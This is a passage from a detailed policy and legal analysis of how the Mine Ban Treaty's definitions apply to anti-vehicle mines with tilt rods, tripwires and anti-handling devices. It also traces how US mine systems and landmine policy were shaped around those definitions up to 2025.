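Three of the four mines also change category while keeping the same name, so a rule has to specify whether it applies to the mine as stored or as laid. The P2 Mk 2 has the highest minimum pressure of the four, which makes it look the safest in storage, but Human Rights Watch cites reports of deminers finding anti-vehicle mines with their pressure plates removed. Slovenia used the distinction between storage and use to defend its own stock, saying that the TMRP-6 works mainly by pressure and that soldiers attach the rod only in exceptional cases, when they expect tanks.

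### What states did with their stocks

In September 2001 the treaty's parties encouraged one another to review their anti-vehicle mines and to consider the experts' recommendations. Canada had already destroyed its stock of tilt-rod mines, which it classed as anti-personnel mines. Britain had destroyed 21,200 tilt-rod fuzes between April 1995 and April 1996, before the treaty existed, although it later argued for a reading of the treaty that would have let it keep them.

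Slovakia and the Czech Republic both held the PD-Mi-PK, a roadside mine with a tripwire option, and the PT-Mi-P, which has a tilt rod. After a study in 2003, Slovakia banned the use of anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or tilt rods and rewrote its army's manuals. A Slovak official told the ICRC in June 2004 that the country was destroying 8,954 PT-Mi-P mines and would keep 100 for training. Later that year, Slovakia's foreign minister said it had either removed such mines from its stocks or adapted them so that they could not work as anti-personnel mines in any circumstances.

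The Czech Republic defended as legal much the same mines that another country banned under the same treaty. Its foreign ministry argued in May 2004 that the treaty "does not ban sensitive fuses that may have unintended effect". The Czech Republic also said that using a tripwire with an anti-vehicle mine does not violate the treaty. A Czech company had offered one such mine, the PD-Mi-PK, for sale in 2001. The government called its mines that can take tilt rods obsolete and expected to retire them within fifteen years.

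Croatia's position was less settled. In May 2003 it told the other parties that a person could certainly set off a TMRP-6 fitted with a tilt rod, and that it was willing to discuss the matter. That October, according to Landmine Monitor, German campaigners reported that a Croatian company had offered the mine for sale at an arms exhibition in Ankara.

Other states kept their mines but restricted them. A Swedish order of March 2001 forbade soldiers to take two types of mine out of storage without removing the tripwires, or to train with the tripwires attached. The Netherlands disposed of 10,000 of its FFV-028 mines and promised not to use the rest unless it could be sure mine detectors would not set them off.

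Hungary's progress is hard to measure because the reported figures conflict. In March 2000 Hungary said that it had destroyed half of its UKA-63 tilt-rod mines and would destroy the remaining 100,000 within two years. Later Landmine Monitor figures, which the ICRC quotes, put the original stock at 400,000 and the number destroyed by the end of 2003 at 40,000. Hungary had at least withdrawn the mines from service and decided not to export them.

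Official reporting did little to clear up such discrepancies. The treaty requires parties to report their banned mines regularly. Landmine Monitor found in 2005 that no party had listed mines with sensitive fuzes in these reports, even though several had destroyed or modified some. Sweden had, however, described its order on tripwires in its 2002 report. Landmine Monitor also warned that states might come to treat a tripwire mine as lawful simply because it had another name. The Czech defence of tripwires came close to this, but the fact sheet gave no example of a maker redesigning a mine to escape the treaty.

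### Anti-avoidance wording in Zambia and Italy

A few states dealt with the problem in their own laws. The Government of Zambia's *Prohibition of Anti-Personnel Mines Act, 2003* repeats the treaty's definition and then adds an anti-avoidance clause. The clause extends the ban to any other mine that "is designed to be or can be detonated by" one of these:

- "a trip-wire or break-wire";
- a weight, direct or indirect, of "less than one hundred and fifty kilograms";
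- a sensitive fuse that a person's presence or contact can "unintentionally" activate;
- an anti-handling device that a person can activate in the same way.

The last item covers any other mine or device that "performs in a manner consistent with" the basic definition. Breaking the ban carries up to seven years in prison.

The words "can be" matter most because they make the maker's purpose irrelevant. The Act doesn't name tilt rods, but a rod that fires at 1.7 kilograms clearly belongs under the third item. The 150-kilogram threshold would also cover real mines. Human Rights Watch lists the Yugoslav TMA-2, which fires at 100 kilograms, among those used in Zambia.

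The ICRC limited its reading of the treaty to mines that a person "easily" sets off, but Zambia's clause has no such limit. If a man jumping down from a truck can press down with a force of more than 158 kilograms, a prosecutor could argue that the clause covers even an M-15 fitted with only its pressure plate, although a court might not call that fuze sensitive. Britain feared similar overreach from the phrase "capable of".

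In Italy, the Camera dei Deputati's *Norme per la messa al bando delle mine antipersona* (1997) instead covers any device "congegnato o adattabile" (built or adaptable), through specific arrangements, so as to explode when a person touches it or comes near. The penalty is three to twelve years in prison. The Camera, Italy's lower house, approved its text in July 1997, a month before the Oslo conference opened. A Senate committee left the definition unchanged when it amended the bill on 24 September, just after the conference ended. Italy told the other parties that the law's definition is wide and makes no exception for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices.

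The word "adaptable" in Italy's law covers a mine at an earlier stage than Zambia's wording does. A P2 Mk 2 still in its crate might already be illegal in Italy, because a soldier can adapt it by removing the plate. Under Zambia's Act, a defendant could argue that nothing under 150 kilograms can set off the complete mine. Zimbabwe's *Anti-Personnel Mines (Prohibition) Act*, published by ZimLII, covers a mine that is "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, which most naturally includes the P2 Mk 2 once someone has removed the plate.

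Italians have disagreed about how far their law goes. A later bill on cluster munitions in the Italian Senate described the law's definition as based on a device's design, not its effects, much as France described the treaty's. But in practice Italy was stricter than its neighbours. It destroyed its MIFF and MUSPA mines, while Germany kept both types. The law's wider wording probably contributed to that, although Italy may have had other reasons for destroying them.

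### How much harm sensitive fuzes did

Britain, which complained in 2003 that nobody had shown sensitive fuzes to be a significant humanitarian problem, called this "the key question".

There was plenty of evidence about anti-vehicle mines in general, but it does not concern people who set them off on foot. The ICRC's *Anti-vehicle mines* (2002) searched news databases and its own records for the fourteen months to August 2000 and found 12 incidents, in which about 100 civilians died and 140 were injured. The incidents it describes involve trucks, buses, cars and vans. In some cases the mine had lain in a road for years.

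*Humanitarian Impact from Mines other than Anti-Personnel Mines* (Moyes, 2004) reports 41 accidents with anti-vehicle mines in Angola in 2003, which killed 22 people and injured 110. The most common anti-vehicle mines in the country were pressure-activated, and the study describes accidents to vehicles on roads. Later global counts don't give a separate figure for mines with sensitive fuzes. *487 casualties of anti-vehicle mines incidents reported in 2017* (2018), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), covers 169 incidents. *Global Mapping and Analysis of Anti-Vehicle Mine Incidents in 2018* (2019), from GICHD and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts 199 incidents and 569 casualties, 53 per cent of them civilians. Both totals include suspected cases.

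Britain had a point about casualties, and these figures do not refute it, but they can't show that the harm was small. The ICRC found that many databases mix casualties from anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines. If a farmer walks into a tilt rod and dies alone, whoever records the death may well assume that an anti-personnel mine caused it. Mines with tilt rods and tripwires may also have caused few deaths because armies laid few of them, so a low death count is weak evidence of how dangerous each one is.

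The better evidence of harm comes from mine clearance. United Nations agencies told the CCW experts in March 2004 that deminers cannot use dogs where anti-vehicle mines have tripwires, breakwires or tilt rods. Moyes agrees, and adds that particularly sensitive fuzes also slow down manual deminers, who each clear perhaps 10 to 20 square metres a day even without them. Aid agencies may be unable to use a road suspected of being mined until someone clears it. But Moyes mostly treats sensitive fuzes as a future problem that would make clearance harder if armies began to use them widely.

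## Anti-handling devices and the word "intentionally"

Armies fit some anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices to stop an enemy from lifting the mines and reusing them. The devices set off the mine when someone tries to move or disarm it. The 1997 treaty does not ban these mines. Under the second sentence of its definition, an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine "as a result of being so equipped". At the Oslo negotiations the ICBL called that sentence "the major weakness in the treaty", according to Human Rights Watch, because it believed that many of these mines endanger civilians in much the same way as anti-personnel mines.

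Soldiers attach some of the devices by hand. Many anti-vehicle mines have a spare threaded hole, called an auxiliary fuze well, for a separate firing device. The American M-5, which fits the M-15 mine, works like a mousetrap. A weight holds down a hinged striker, which springs up when the load on it drops by as little as 2.25 kilograms. Another American device, the M-142, can respond to pressure, a pull, or the release of either. A pull of 3 kilograms is enough to trigger it, so a soldier could also rig it with a tripwire.

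Manufacturers build other devices into the mine, often with no external sign of them. In a "ball in cage" device, a metal ball inside a metal housing rolls when the mine moves and closes an electrical circuit, which fires the mine. The device works for as long as its battery lasts. The ICRC's report on the 2001 expert meeting also describes mercury switches and electronic sensors that fire when the mine tilts by more than 20 to 40 degrees. These are found on mines scattered by aircraft, rockets or vehicles. Such mines lie on the surface, often under leaves or debris, where a passer-by can easily knock them.

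### Two amendments in Oslo

Maslen and Herby report that the exception, which repeats what many states had declared about the 1996 protocol, first appeared in Austria's second draft of the new treaty in March 1997. The draft also kept the protocol's definition of an anti-handling device: a device "intended to protect a mine" that activates when someone tries to "tamper with" the mine.

The working group on definitions first met on 3 September. The United States wanted its mixed systems to count as anti-handling devices. It argued that these systems were less dangerous to civilians than the anti-vehicle mines the draft already allowed. Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not allow anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices that an innocent act would set off.

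The next day, according to Stephen Goose's account for Human Rights Watch, Britain proposed covering devices that activate when someone attempts to "tamper with or otherwise disturb" the mine. Norway asked to insert "intentionally" before "disturb". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the Organisation of African Unity) supported Norway, as did the ICBL and the ICRC. Sweden preferred the British text. The chair, Thomas Hajnoczi, said Norway had the most support and asked for consensus. Britain wanted time to consider, and accepted "intentionally" on 5 September.

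Britain's wording described the mechanism more accurately, because a ball in a cage responds to any disturbance, whoever causes it and for whatever reason. But that wording would also have exempted a mine that explodes when a child kicks it. Norway's supporters repeatedly said that "intentionally" was needed to establish that a mine which explodes from an "unintentional or innocent act" is an anti-personnel mine, even if an anti-handling device sets it off. Maslen and Herby, both members of the ICRC's delegation, call this the "doctrine of the innocent act". Under it, a mechanism so sensitive that a mere touch sets off the mine is not an anti-handling device.

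Human Rights Watch presents the whole phrase "or otherwise intentionally disturb" as the negotiators' response to the ICBL's worry about the exception, but that is true only of the word Norway added, "intentionally". The full phrase probably made the exception a little wider than in the 1996 text, since it added other deliberate disturbances to tampering. Norway's word stopped Britain's amendment from widening it much further.

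The final text also lacks the word "only". It covers a device that activates when someone intentionally disturbs the mine, and a mercury switch does that, even if it also fires when a farmer stumbles over the mine. On this reading, "intentionally" excludes nothing, because no device fires on accidental knocks but ignores deliberate ones. This is a good reason to read "only" into the text, as Norway's supporters evidently did. But hardly any device fires only on deliberate acts, so a strict reading would exempt almost nothing. A workable reading has to tolerate rare accidental activations, but the treaty sets no limit on how many.

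### Movement and motive

In *Implementation of Article 2* (2002), Austria tried to define "intentionally". Under its definition, a person's conduct must be aimed at disturbing the mine, for example by removing it, destroying it or disrupting its mechanism, but the person does not have to know that the object is a mine. Austria would therefore accept a device that kills someone who picks up a strange canister in a field, but not one "designed to activate through conduct not aimed at disturbing the mine".

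Norway's supporters in Oslo had treated "unintentional" and "innocent" as near synonyms. On Austria's reading the two words differ, because a child who picks up a mine out of curiosity acts innocently but intentionally. The table applies both ideas to a mine on the surface with a tilt switch set to 30 degrees.

| Act (angles invented) | Tilt | Does the mine explode? | Intentional, on Austria's reading? | Innocent? |
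|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy engineer eases up one edge to look underneath | 10° | No | Yes | No |
| Farmer trips over the mine in long grass | 45° | Yes | No | Yes |
| Child picks it up | 60° | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy soldier carries it off to lay elsewhere | 60° | Yes | Yes | No |

The switch measures the angle of the mine, which is little evidence of what the person was trying to do, because the child and the soldier tilt it equally far.

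Making the switch less sensitive would not necessarily help. A trained engineer moves a mine slowly and as little as possible, while someone who trips over it may send it rolling. As the threshold rises, the mine could therefore become safe for the engineer to handle before it becomes safe for the farmer to trip over. Burying the mine does more to separate deliberate handling from accidental contact, since a person has to dig before lifting it, and few people do that unintentionally.

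Laws often depend on intention, as when they distinguish murder from an accident. But a court judges intention after the act, for a particular person, using evidence of what that person did. A state that joins the mine treaty has to classify a stored device before anyone has disturbed it, based on what unknown people might later be trying to do.

### Why armies wanted sensitive devices

The experts at the 2001 meeting suggested design practices for each type of fuze but could not agree on any for anti-handling devices. Several thought it would be technically difficult to distinguish an accidental knock from an attempt to clear the mine. The experts encouraged more research and suggested that states review their existing devices, find out how the sensitivities had been chosen, and identify the lowest sensitivity that would still serve the military purpose.

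That job depends on the device being hard to defeat. Many of the experts said armies still needed such devices to hinder clearance by hand and by machine. The enemy has to slow down if a mine might have one, even when nobody has fitted any. An explosion also shows defenders where the enemy is. And a device can stop the enemy from reusing a mine or studying an advanced fuze, because it destroys both.

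One expert doubted that buried mines in a planned minefield needed anti-handling devices. Armies are supposed to watch such minefields and cover them with fire, and ground sensors or flares could reveal an enemy without killing anyone. The experts also discussed the Gulf War, in which armies breached minefields quickly with ploughs, flails and explosive charges and relied less on soldiers clearing mines by hand. This weakened the case for the devices but did not remove the worry that mines could be reused.

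Many experts preferred to limit how long scattered mines and their anti-handling devices stay active, by having them self-destruct or become inert. Military doctrine was already moving towards lifetimes of four to six days. A shorter lifetime puts fewer civilians at risk, but it does not determine whether a mine is an anti-personnel mine when it is first deployed.

### How owners defended their mines

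By 2002 several governments had explained why particular mines complied with the treaty. Human Rights Watch collected their answers.

| Owner and mine | Defence | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Pz 88 | Setting off the device takes more disturbance than an unintentional act | The force or movement that fires it |
| Belgium, HPD F2 | Setting off the device takes more force than an unintentional act | The same |
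| France, HPD F2 | No device "specifically conceived" to prevent lifting; the mine lies buried, so nobody removes it by accident | How the mine reacts when moved, and whether soldiers always bury it |
| France, ACPR F1 | It has a fuze well for a pull device, but the army forbids that use | The order, and whether soldiers obey it in war |
| Spain, C-5 | Spanish law concerns mines designed to be set off by people | Only the law, since the defence makes no claim about sensitivity |
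| Germany, AT2 | None recorded for this mine | The force or movement that fires it |

Belgium defended the mine by citing the force needed to set it off, whereas France defended the same mine by denying that it had a purpose-built anti-lifting device. Both statements could be true and the mine could still be unsafe to move, because a magnetic fuze can itself react to the movement. According to Human Rights Watch, an American manual includes this warning for a mine Britain bought that has no internal anti-handling device. An assurance that nobody "specifically conceived" a device to prevent lifting therefore does not show that the mine is safe to move.

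France's argument about burial is the most convincing of these defences, because it relies on a physical fact that separates most accidents from most deliberate acts. However, a plough or a flood can shift a buried mine. The argument also would not apply to the Disp F1, another French magnetic mine, when soldiers deliver it from a distance, because it would then lie on the surface. The defence of the ACPR F1 depends on soldiers following an order, which might not be enough under Italy's law, since that law covers devices that someone can adapt.

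Spain simply applied the design test in its answer. Its foreign ministry said that anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices "will not be treated as antipersonnel landmines", which gives the word "intentionally" no effect. Some versions of the C-5 have such devices, and Human Rights Watch lists the mine's Italian original among those with a ball in a cage.

The AT2 is a harder case than any buried mine. Vehicles and rockets scatter it, and it reportedly also has a ball in a cage. According to the encyclopedia entry *AT2 mine*, it weighs 2.2 kilograms, stands on fold-out legs and has a thin sensor wire that reaches 70 centimetres above the ground. A person walking through grass at night could plausibly knock it over. *AT2 mine* also reports that the mine destroys itself within four days, and that Italy destroyed 45,000 of them because it thought a person could set off the fuze.

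In 2001 the German government held that the treaty did not cover anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. In a 2005 letter to the ICBL, it said that mines a person can set off accidentally are prohibited, and it made no exception for those with sensitive anti-handling devices. The passage of the letter that the ICRC quotes does not name any mine. Germany kept the AT2 and later gave some to Ukraine, so it presumably thinks that a person cannot set off that mine accidentally. Norway, which had proposed the word "intentionally", also stocked the AT2 and the HPD F2 in 2002.

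In March 2001 the British MP Frank Cook asked the defence minister, John Spellar, what representations he had received about anti-handling devices. Spellar gave a general assurance that British anti-tank mines were "fully compliant" with the treaty (Hansard, 2001). Defence officials also said that Britain had no "very sensitive" anti-disturbance devices, but did not define the term. The French government likewise told the National Assembly that the treaty did not apply to any of the five types of anti-tank mine in French service.

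### Nothing to report

According to Human Rights Watch, none of these governments supplied the technical details behind its answer. The treaty did not require them to, because its reporting duty covers only anti-personnel mines. Once a state classes a mine as a lawful anti-vehicle mine, it does not have to provide the data outsiders would need to check that classification.

Landmine Monitor (2001) reports that an official at Slovakia's defence ministry made this argument openly in January 2001, saying that Slovakia did not have to provide information on anti-handling devices, "since no nation has done so", and that the treaty did not require any country to. Slovakia may have had nothing to hide. It destroyed all its PT-Mi-K mines with anti-lift mechanisms and later banned the use of the Ro-3 anti-handling device with mines.

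Without data, critics could not classify the mines either. In a fact sheet for Landmine Monitor, Human Rights Watch listed dozens of mines that an unintentional act might set off, but said it was not making "a definitive determination" about any of them. It asked governments which devices, if any, were safe for civilians and whether burying a mine made a difference. Human Rights Watch also counted tripwires and tilt rods as anti-handling devices under the treaty, though it thought their use was prohibited. The ICBL later took the opposite view of such fuzes, as described above.

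France had a national commission, CNEMA, to oversee the ban, and it put the treaty's definition among its main concerns. It noted that three French magnetic mines, including the HPD F2, should not in theory explode because a person is nearby, but it recommended tests to confirm that the treaty allows them.

Austria's second statement from May 2002, *Address the humanitarian problems of mines that may pose similar risks* (2002), described the design test and the function test as equally compatible with good faith and called interpretation the responsibility of each party. Austria had an interest in this view because it owned the Pz 88. But its ambassador had chaired the working group, so the statement counts against the claim that the negotiators had settled the matter.

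In the model of gaming above, the redesign cost *r* is almost zero for an owner who can make a sensitive device lawful by describing it as insensitive, because the mine stays the same. Nobody has shown that Austria or Belgium did this, and their devices may well be as hard to set off as they said. But a dishonest owner could give the same answer as an honest one, and other states would have no way to tell them apart.

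### The case for the exception

Some campaigners suspected that armies had prepared to use the exception before it existed. In *Antivehicle Mines with Antipersonnel Effects*, a report for the German Initiative to Ban Landmines, Küchenmeister claims that military requirements in the early 1990s called for anti-handling devices on anti-vehicle mines "in view of a future mine ban". But the report's summary does not identify an army or a document, and the devices had obvious uses even without a ban.

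Those uses are the best argument for the exception. An anti-lift device under a buried mine reacts only when the mine is lifted, so someone who walks over the mine is in no more danger than without it. An army that wants to stop enemy soldiers from taking its mines is not trying to recreate the anti-personnel mine. The negotiators therefore had a reason to treat deliberate tampering separately. Canada, which supported Norway in Oslo, said in 2001 that it did not accept that all anti-handling devices could go off from an unintentional disturbance.

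This argument is weaker for humanitarian deminers, whom the devices endanger because they handle mines on purpose. It also supports a narrower exception than the one in the treaty. The negotiators could have exempted only devices that fire when someone lifts a buried mine, a condition an inspector could test. That rule would not have exempted the AT2 and other scattered mines with anti-handling devices, so their owners would probably have resisted it more than they resisted the word "intentionally".

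National laws have dealt with the exception differently. Zambia's Act removes it for any device that a person can activate unintentionally. Kenya's foreign minister argued in 2004 that a mine with such a device "squarely fits" the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Yet Kenya's *Prohibition of Anti-Personnel Mines Act* (2015) copies the treaty's definition of an anti-handling device word for word. The Act extends the ban from mines "designed" to be set off by people to those "designed, altered or intended" to be, but it extends the exception for anti-vehicle mines in the same way. An owner can therefore argue that a mine is exempt because the owner intended it to be set off by vehicles.

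In a May 2001 statement, Italy told the other parties that it would have no problem with a stricter Article 2, since its own law already omits the exception. But it advised against amending the treaty at that stage because it wanted "major partners" to join first.

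## American mine systems built around the definitions

The United States never joined the 1997 treaty, so none of its mines could breach it. It joined the 1996 protocol in 1999, and since 1996 its presidents have set national limits on anti-personnel mines. American officials tried to shape the treaty's definition during negotiations. Afterwards the Pentagon designed weapons to fit its own government's rules, which the government could change when they became inconvenient.

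In 1994 the United States became the first country to call for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business?* (2005). President Clinton declined to sign the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 but set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon had found and fielded alternatives. Under his plan, the armed forces would stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006. The plan exempted anti-personnel mines in mixed systems.

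### Gator and its "anti-handling devices"

Gator is an air-dropped system that mixes anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. Its dispenser opens in the air and scatters up to 94 small mines, according to Common Dreams, which cites the investigative group Bellingcat. The War Zone (2026) lists 22 BLU-92/B anti-personnel mines in one version, which leaves 72 BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. An average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres.

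*Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997), a White House fact sheet issued the day before the Oslo conference adopted the treaty, gave the 22 small mines another name. It said American anti-tank systems have "submunitions, i.e., anti-handling devices", that protect the anti-tank mines by stopping enemy foot soldiers from quickly clearing them. But the fact sheet's last line, which gives test results for "32,000 APL", still uses the usual American abbreviation for anti-personnel landmines.

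The new label did not fit the definition being negotiated in Oslo. An anti-handling device had to be "part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine" it protected, and had to activate when someone tampered with that mine. Gator's anti-personnel mines land around the anti-tank mines, unattached to them, and a soldier can set one off without touching an anti-tank mine. The United States therefore had to ask the negotiators for an exception, which they refused.

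The small mines do protect the large ones, as the White House said, but armies have long laid ordinary anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines for the same reason. If that purpose exempted a mine from the ban, any army could have kept its anti-personnel mines by laying a few anti-tank mines among them.

The United States also tried to win an exemption for mines that destroy themselves, and sent generals to persuade its closest allies. Stephen Goose, whose account of the Oslo talks appears above, explained in 2004 why they didn't succeed. Self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail. Armies scatter these mines in large numbers, over areas too wide to map or mark, and until the mines expire they are as indiscriminate as any others. Many governments also thought it unacceptable to let rich countries keep expensive mines while poorer ones gave up the cheap mines they could afford. An exemption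 that only a few armies could afford to use would have made the ban harder for everyone else to accept, however safe the mines were.

According to the White House, the anti-personnel submunitions were "essential to the effectiveness" of the minefield. The Pentagon's own purchases cast some doubt on this. Volcano, another American scattering system, originally used canisters that each held five anti-vehicle mines and one anti-personnel mine. Congress had scheduled a one-year halt to the use of anti-personnel mines from February 1999. The halt never took effect, but the Pentagon prepared for it with a new canister, the M87A1, which holds six anti-vehicle mines and no anti-personnel mines. Britain ordered this version in 1996, a year before the White House fact sheet, in a contract worth more than $100 million. By 2004 American factories had made 191,000 of the mines. The redesign was compliant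 because it removed the mine that people on foot set off. The all-anti-vehicle version was evidently good enough to buy and export, though this doesn't prove that it worked as well as the original.

The military value of American minefields was also disputed. The White House credited Gator with protecting the flanks of American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. But Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said in 1995 that he knew of no situation in that war, or in Korea, Southeast Asia or Panama, where American mines had truly channelled the enemy into a destructive pattern. He also said, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else." The Quaker lobby group FCNL (2021) quotes both remarks.

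### RADAM, a new bundle of old mines

Clinton's exception for mixed systems created an incentive to pack anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines. The Army held 8.4 million ADAM mines, small anti-personnel mines that are delivered by artillery shells and destroy themselves after a time. Because their shells contain no anti-tank mines, the plan would have made them unusable outside Korea from 2003, while identical mines packed with anti-tank mines would have remained usable.

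The Pentagon then funded the Remote Area Denial Artillery Munition (RADAM), which would have packed existing anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines into a new mixed system. ADAM was the obvious source of the anti-personnel mines. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in fiscal 2002, after spending $12.1 million and producing no munitions.

Between fiscal 1999 and 2004, the Pentagon spent over $319 million on programmes to develop "alternatives" to anti-personnel mines, which were meant to help the United States give those mines up. One of the programmes, RADAM, was for a weapon that itself contained anti-personnel mines. It could qualify as an alternative because of what Clinton had promised Congress as a condition of ratifying the 1996 protocol. He certified that the search would consider only whether a technology was intended to match the military effectiveness of the mine it replaced, and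 whether it was affordable. Compliance with the 1997 treaty was not a criterion, so the money could be spent on repackaging anti-personnel mines.

RADAM is as clear a case of bundling as the mine record offers. It would have made anti-personnel mines permissible under a national rule that had forbidden them, without changing how they worked or whom they could hurt. The Army's reasons for wanting it are less clear. Planners might have wanted a shell that delivers both kinds of mine regardless of the rule, because it lets a gun crew lay a mixed minefield with fewer rounds. The cancellation is not evidence that anyone objected to the evasion. It came during a two-and-a-half-year policy review that ended with the government dropping the distinction RADAM had exploited.

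### Spider and the override

Spider uses a control unit to monitor up to 84 munitions, which soldiers place by hand and which each throw out tripwires. When someone touches a wire, the operator receives an alert and decides whether to fire, with either a lethal or a non-lethal charge. In this mode Spider is command-detonated rather than set off by the victim, so the treaty would permit it.

The original design also had what became known as a "battlefield override". An operator could use the software to let anyone who touched the wire set off the explosion without his involvement, and he could take back control at any time. In a 2001 report to Congress, the Pentagon said the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a system without this feature would be inadequate in combat and against electronic countermeasures. This is a serious argument, because an enemy who jams the radio link to a command-detonated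 minefield has in effect cleared it, at least for a while.

The override would have brought Spider under the treaty's ban under either of the readings its parties disputed. Britain's version of the design test would have covered Spider because the Pentagon had said in writing that it wanted targets to be able to set off the munitions. The function test also covers Spider whenever the override is on. A treaty party could not have avoided the ban by promising to leave the override off, because the treaty also bans stockpiling a mine that meets the definition.

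Matrix, a spin-off developed more quickly, raised a similar question, though less is known about it. It let a soldier with a laptop fire Claymore mines by radio. A Claymore sprays fragments in one direction, and the treaty allows it if an operator fires it but not if a tripwire does. The Army reportedly planned to send 25 Matrix systems to Iraq by May 2005. The programme manager told Human Rights Watch that Matrix fired existing Claymores, used sensors and visual identification, and had no tripwires. However, the Pentagon would not give a concrete assurance that a civilian could not set one off.

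In June 2005 Richard Kidd, a State Department official, wrote to campaigners that Matrix was "not a landmine" but called Spider a "short-duration landmine". In 2018 the Army insisted that Spider was not a landmine either, though by then there was a better reason to say so.

Congress had applied most of the pressure. In a report on the fiscal 2003 defence budget, it had told the Army to make its next "intelligent minefield" comply with the 1997 treaty, although the United States had not joined. That project, later called the Intelligent Munitions System, was to have both operator control and an "autonomous mode". At the end of 2005 Congress delayed the decision on producing Spider until the Army reported on whether new mine technologies could have indiscriminate effects. Human Rights Watch says Congress required the report because of the override.

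In the summer of 2006, Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced the Victim-Activated Landmine Abolition Act, which would have stopped the government from buying landmines "or other weapons" designed to be victim-activated. Under that wording, calling Spider a networked munition instead of a mine would not have exempted it. The bill never became law. In July, before Congress had received the Army's report, the Pentagon announced a $31 million contract for initial production of Spider "network command munitions", without mentioning the override.

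The Army's public literature later gave no sign that Spider's automatic mode still existed. Soldiers received the first Spiders in Afghanistan in 2009. When the Army tested an upgrade in 2018, C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported that the Army distinguished Spider from "victim-activated systems" because it had a human operator.

If the override is gone, Spider is a compliant redesign, and opposition in Congress probably helped make it one. The redesign makes more work for the Army, since operators have to watch the minefield and keep a network running, which an ordinary mine doesn't require. Compliance is also hard to verify. Both versions of Spider have the same tripwires and explosives. The difference is in the software, which an outsider can't see and where an engineer could presumably restore the override. An inspector could, by contrast, recognize a tilt rod on an anti-tank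 mine. Autonomous weapons present the same difficulty as Spider, since human control may also be a software setting.

### From "anti-personnel" to "persistent"

In February 2004 the Bush administration abandoned the goal of joining the treaty. It decided instead to give up "persistent" landmines of all types, meaning mines that do not destroy themselves, and to keep the rest. The policy allowed US forces to use self-destructing anti-personnel mines, which the treaty bans, anywhere and with no end date. It also committed them to giving up persistent anti-vehicle mines after 2010, though the treaty allows those.

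The table compares the status of the same mines outside Korea under the treaty, Clinton's plan from 2003, and the 2004 policy after its transition period.

| Mine | 1997 treaty | Clinton's plan | 2004 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-15 with pressure plate only | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| M-15 with tilt rod | Disputed | Allowed | Banned |
| M14, a small anti-personnel mine | Banned | Banned | Banned |
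| ADAM | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Anti-personnel mines in Gator | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| M87A1 Volcano | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2004 policy is simpler and stricter on the M-15 than the treaty, whose parties argued for a decade over the mine's tilt rod. The policy bans the M-15 with any fuze because the mine has no self-destruct mechanism. The Pentagon began disposing of such mines in 2004, and shipped 77,171 M-15s and M-19s to Iraq to help blow up captured ammunition. This part of the policy addressed the harm from old anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty had not addressed.

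The policy was much looser on anti-personnel mines. It permitted most of the American stock of 10.4 million, including the ADAM mines, which would otherwise have needed a redesign like RADAM. A government that writes its own rule can avoid the redesign cost *r* by changing what the rule permits, as the United States did here through a policy review.

The same announcement included a promise to have no undetectable mines within a year. The M14 is nearly all plastic, which makes it very hard to find with a metal detector. The 1996 protocol requires an anti-personnel mine to give a detector at least the signal that 8 grams of iron would. The United States met this requirement by permanently attaching metal washers to the 696,600 M14s it kept for Korea. The washers serve the rule's purpose, which is to let people find mines and clear them. But the modified M14 still explodes under a civilian's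 foot, which is a reason to want a different rule, such as the 1997 treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they are detectable.

Later presidents alternated between restricting all anti-personnel mines, the treaty's category, and restricting only persistent ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) describes the changes. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped acquiring anti-personnel mines of any kind and limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. The Trump administration cancelled this policy in January 2020. The Biden administration restored the Korean limit in June 2022 and promised not to transfer anti-personnel mines. Although it had formally adopted the treaty's category, it still found the distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines useful in November 2024, when it announced that it would send non-persistent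 ones to Ukraine.

On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the Biden policy with an interim one. The memorandum from the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, repeats most of the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) almost word for word. Both define persistent mines as those that "do not incorporate self-destruction mechanisms and self-deactivation features", and both require every activated mine to self-destruct within 30 days. Both let regional commanders approve non-persistent mines anywhere in the world in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances".

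The 2025 policy also narrowed the disposal of persistent mines, a change that has attracted less attention than the end of the geographic limits. Under the 2020 policy, the United States continued to dispose of the persistent mines left in inactive stockpiles, whereas under the 2025 policy it disposes of a mine only if it is inoperable or unsafe. It still promises not to use persistent mines but no longer promises to get rid of those that work, so a future secretary could allow their use again by signing another memorandum. Parties to the 1997 treaty have to destroy their stocks, which makes returning to mines slower and more expensive.

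Hegseth gave his officials 90 days to recommend a permanent policy, which put the deadline in early March 2026. In a letter to him dated 3 April, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked what the current policy was and whether it had recently changed. The interim policy remains in force until he signs a new one.

### Does self-destruction remove the harm?

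The official case for the persistence line is that mines cause most of their suffering after the fighting, when civilians return to uncleared land, and a mine that has already blown itself up cannot hurt them. American mines have two safeguards. A timer explodes the mine after a set period, which in the 1997 fact sheet was 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery soon runs down, and the fuze cannot fire without power.

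In 1997 the White House put the chance that a self-destructing mine would be inert within 90 days at better than 99.99 per cent. It added that only one of the 32,000 mines tested had self-destructed late, by an hour. In 2020 officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine staying active beyond its set period at 6 in a million (The Washington Times, 2020).

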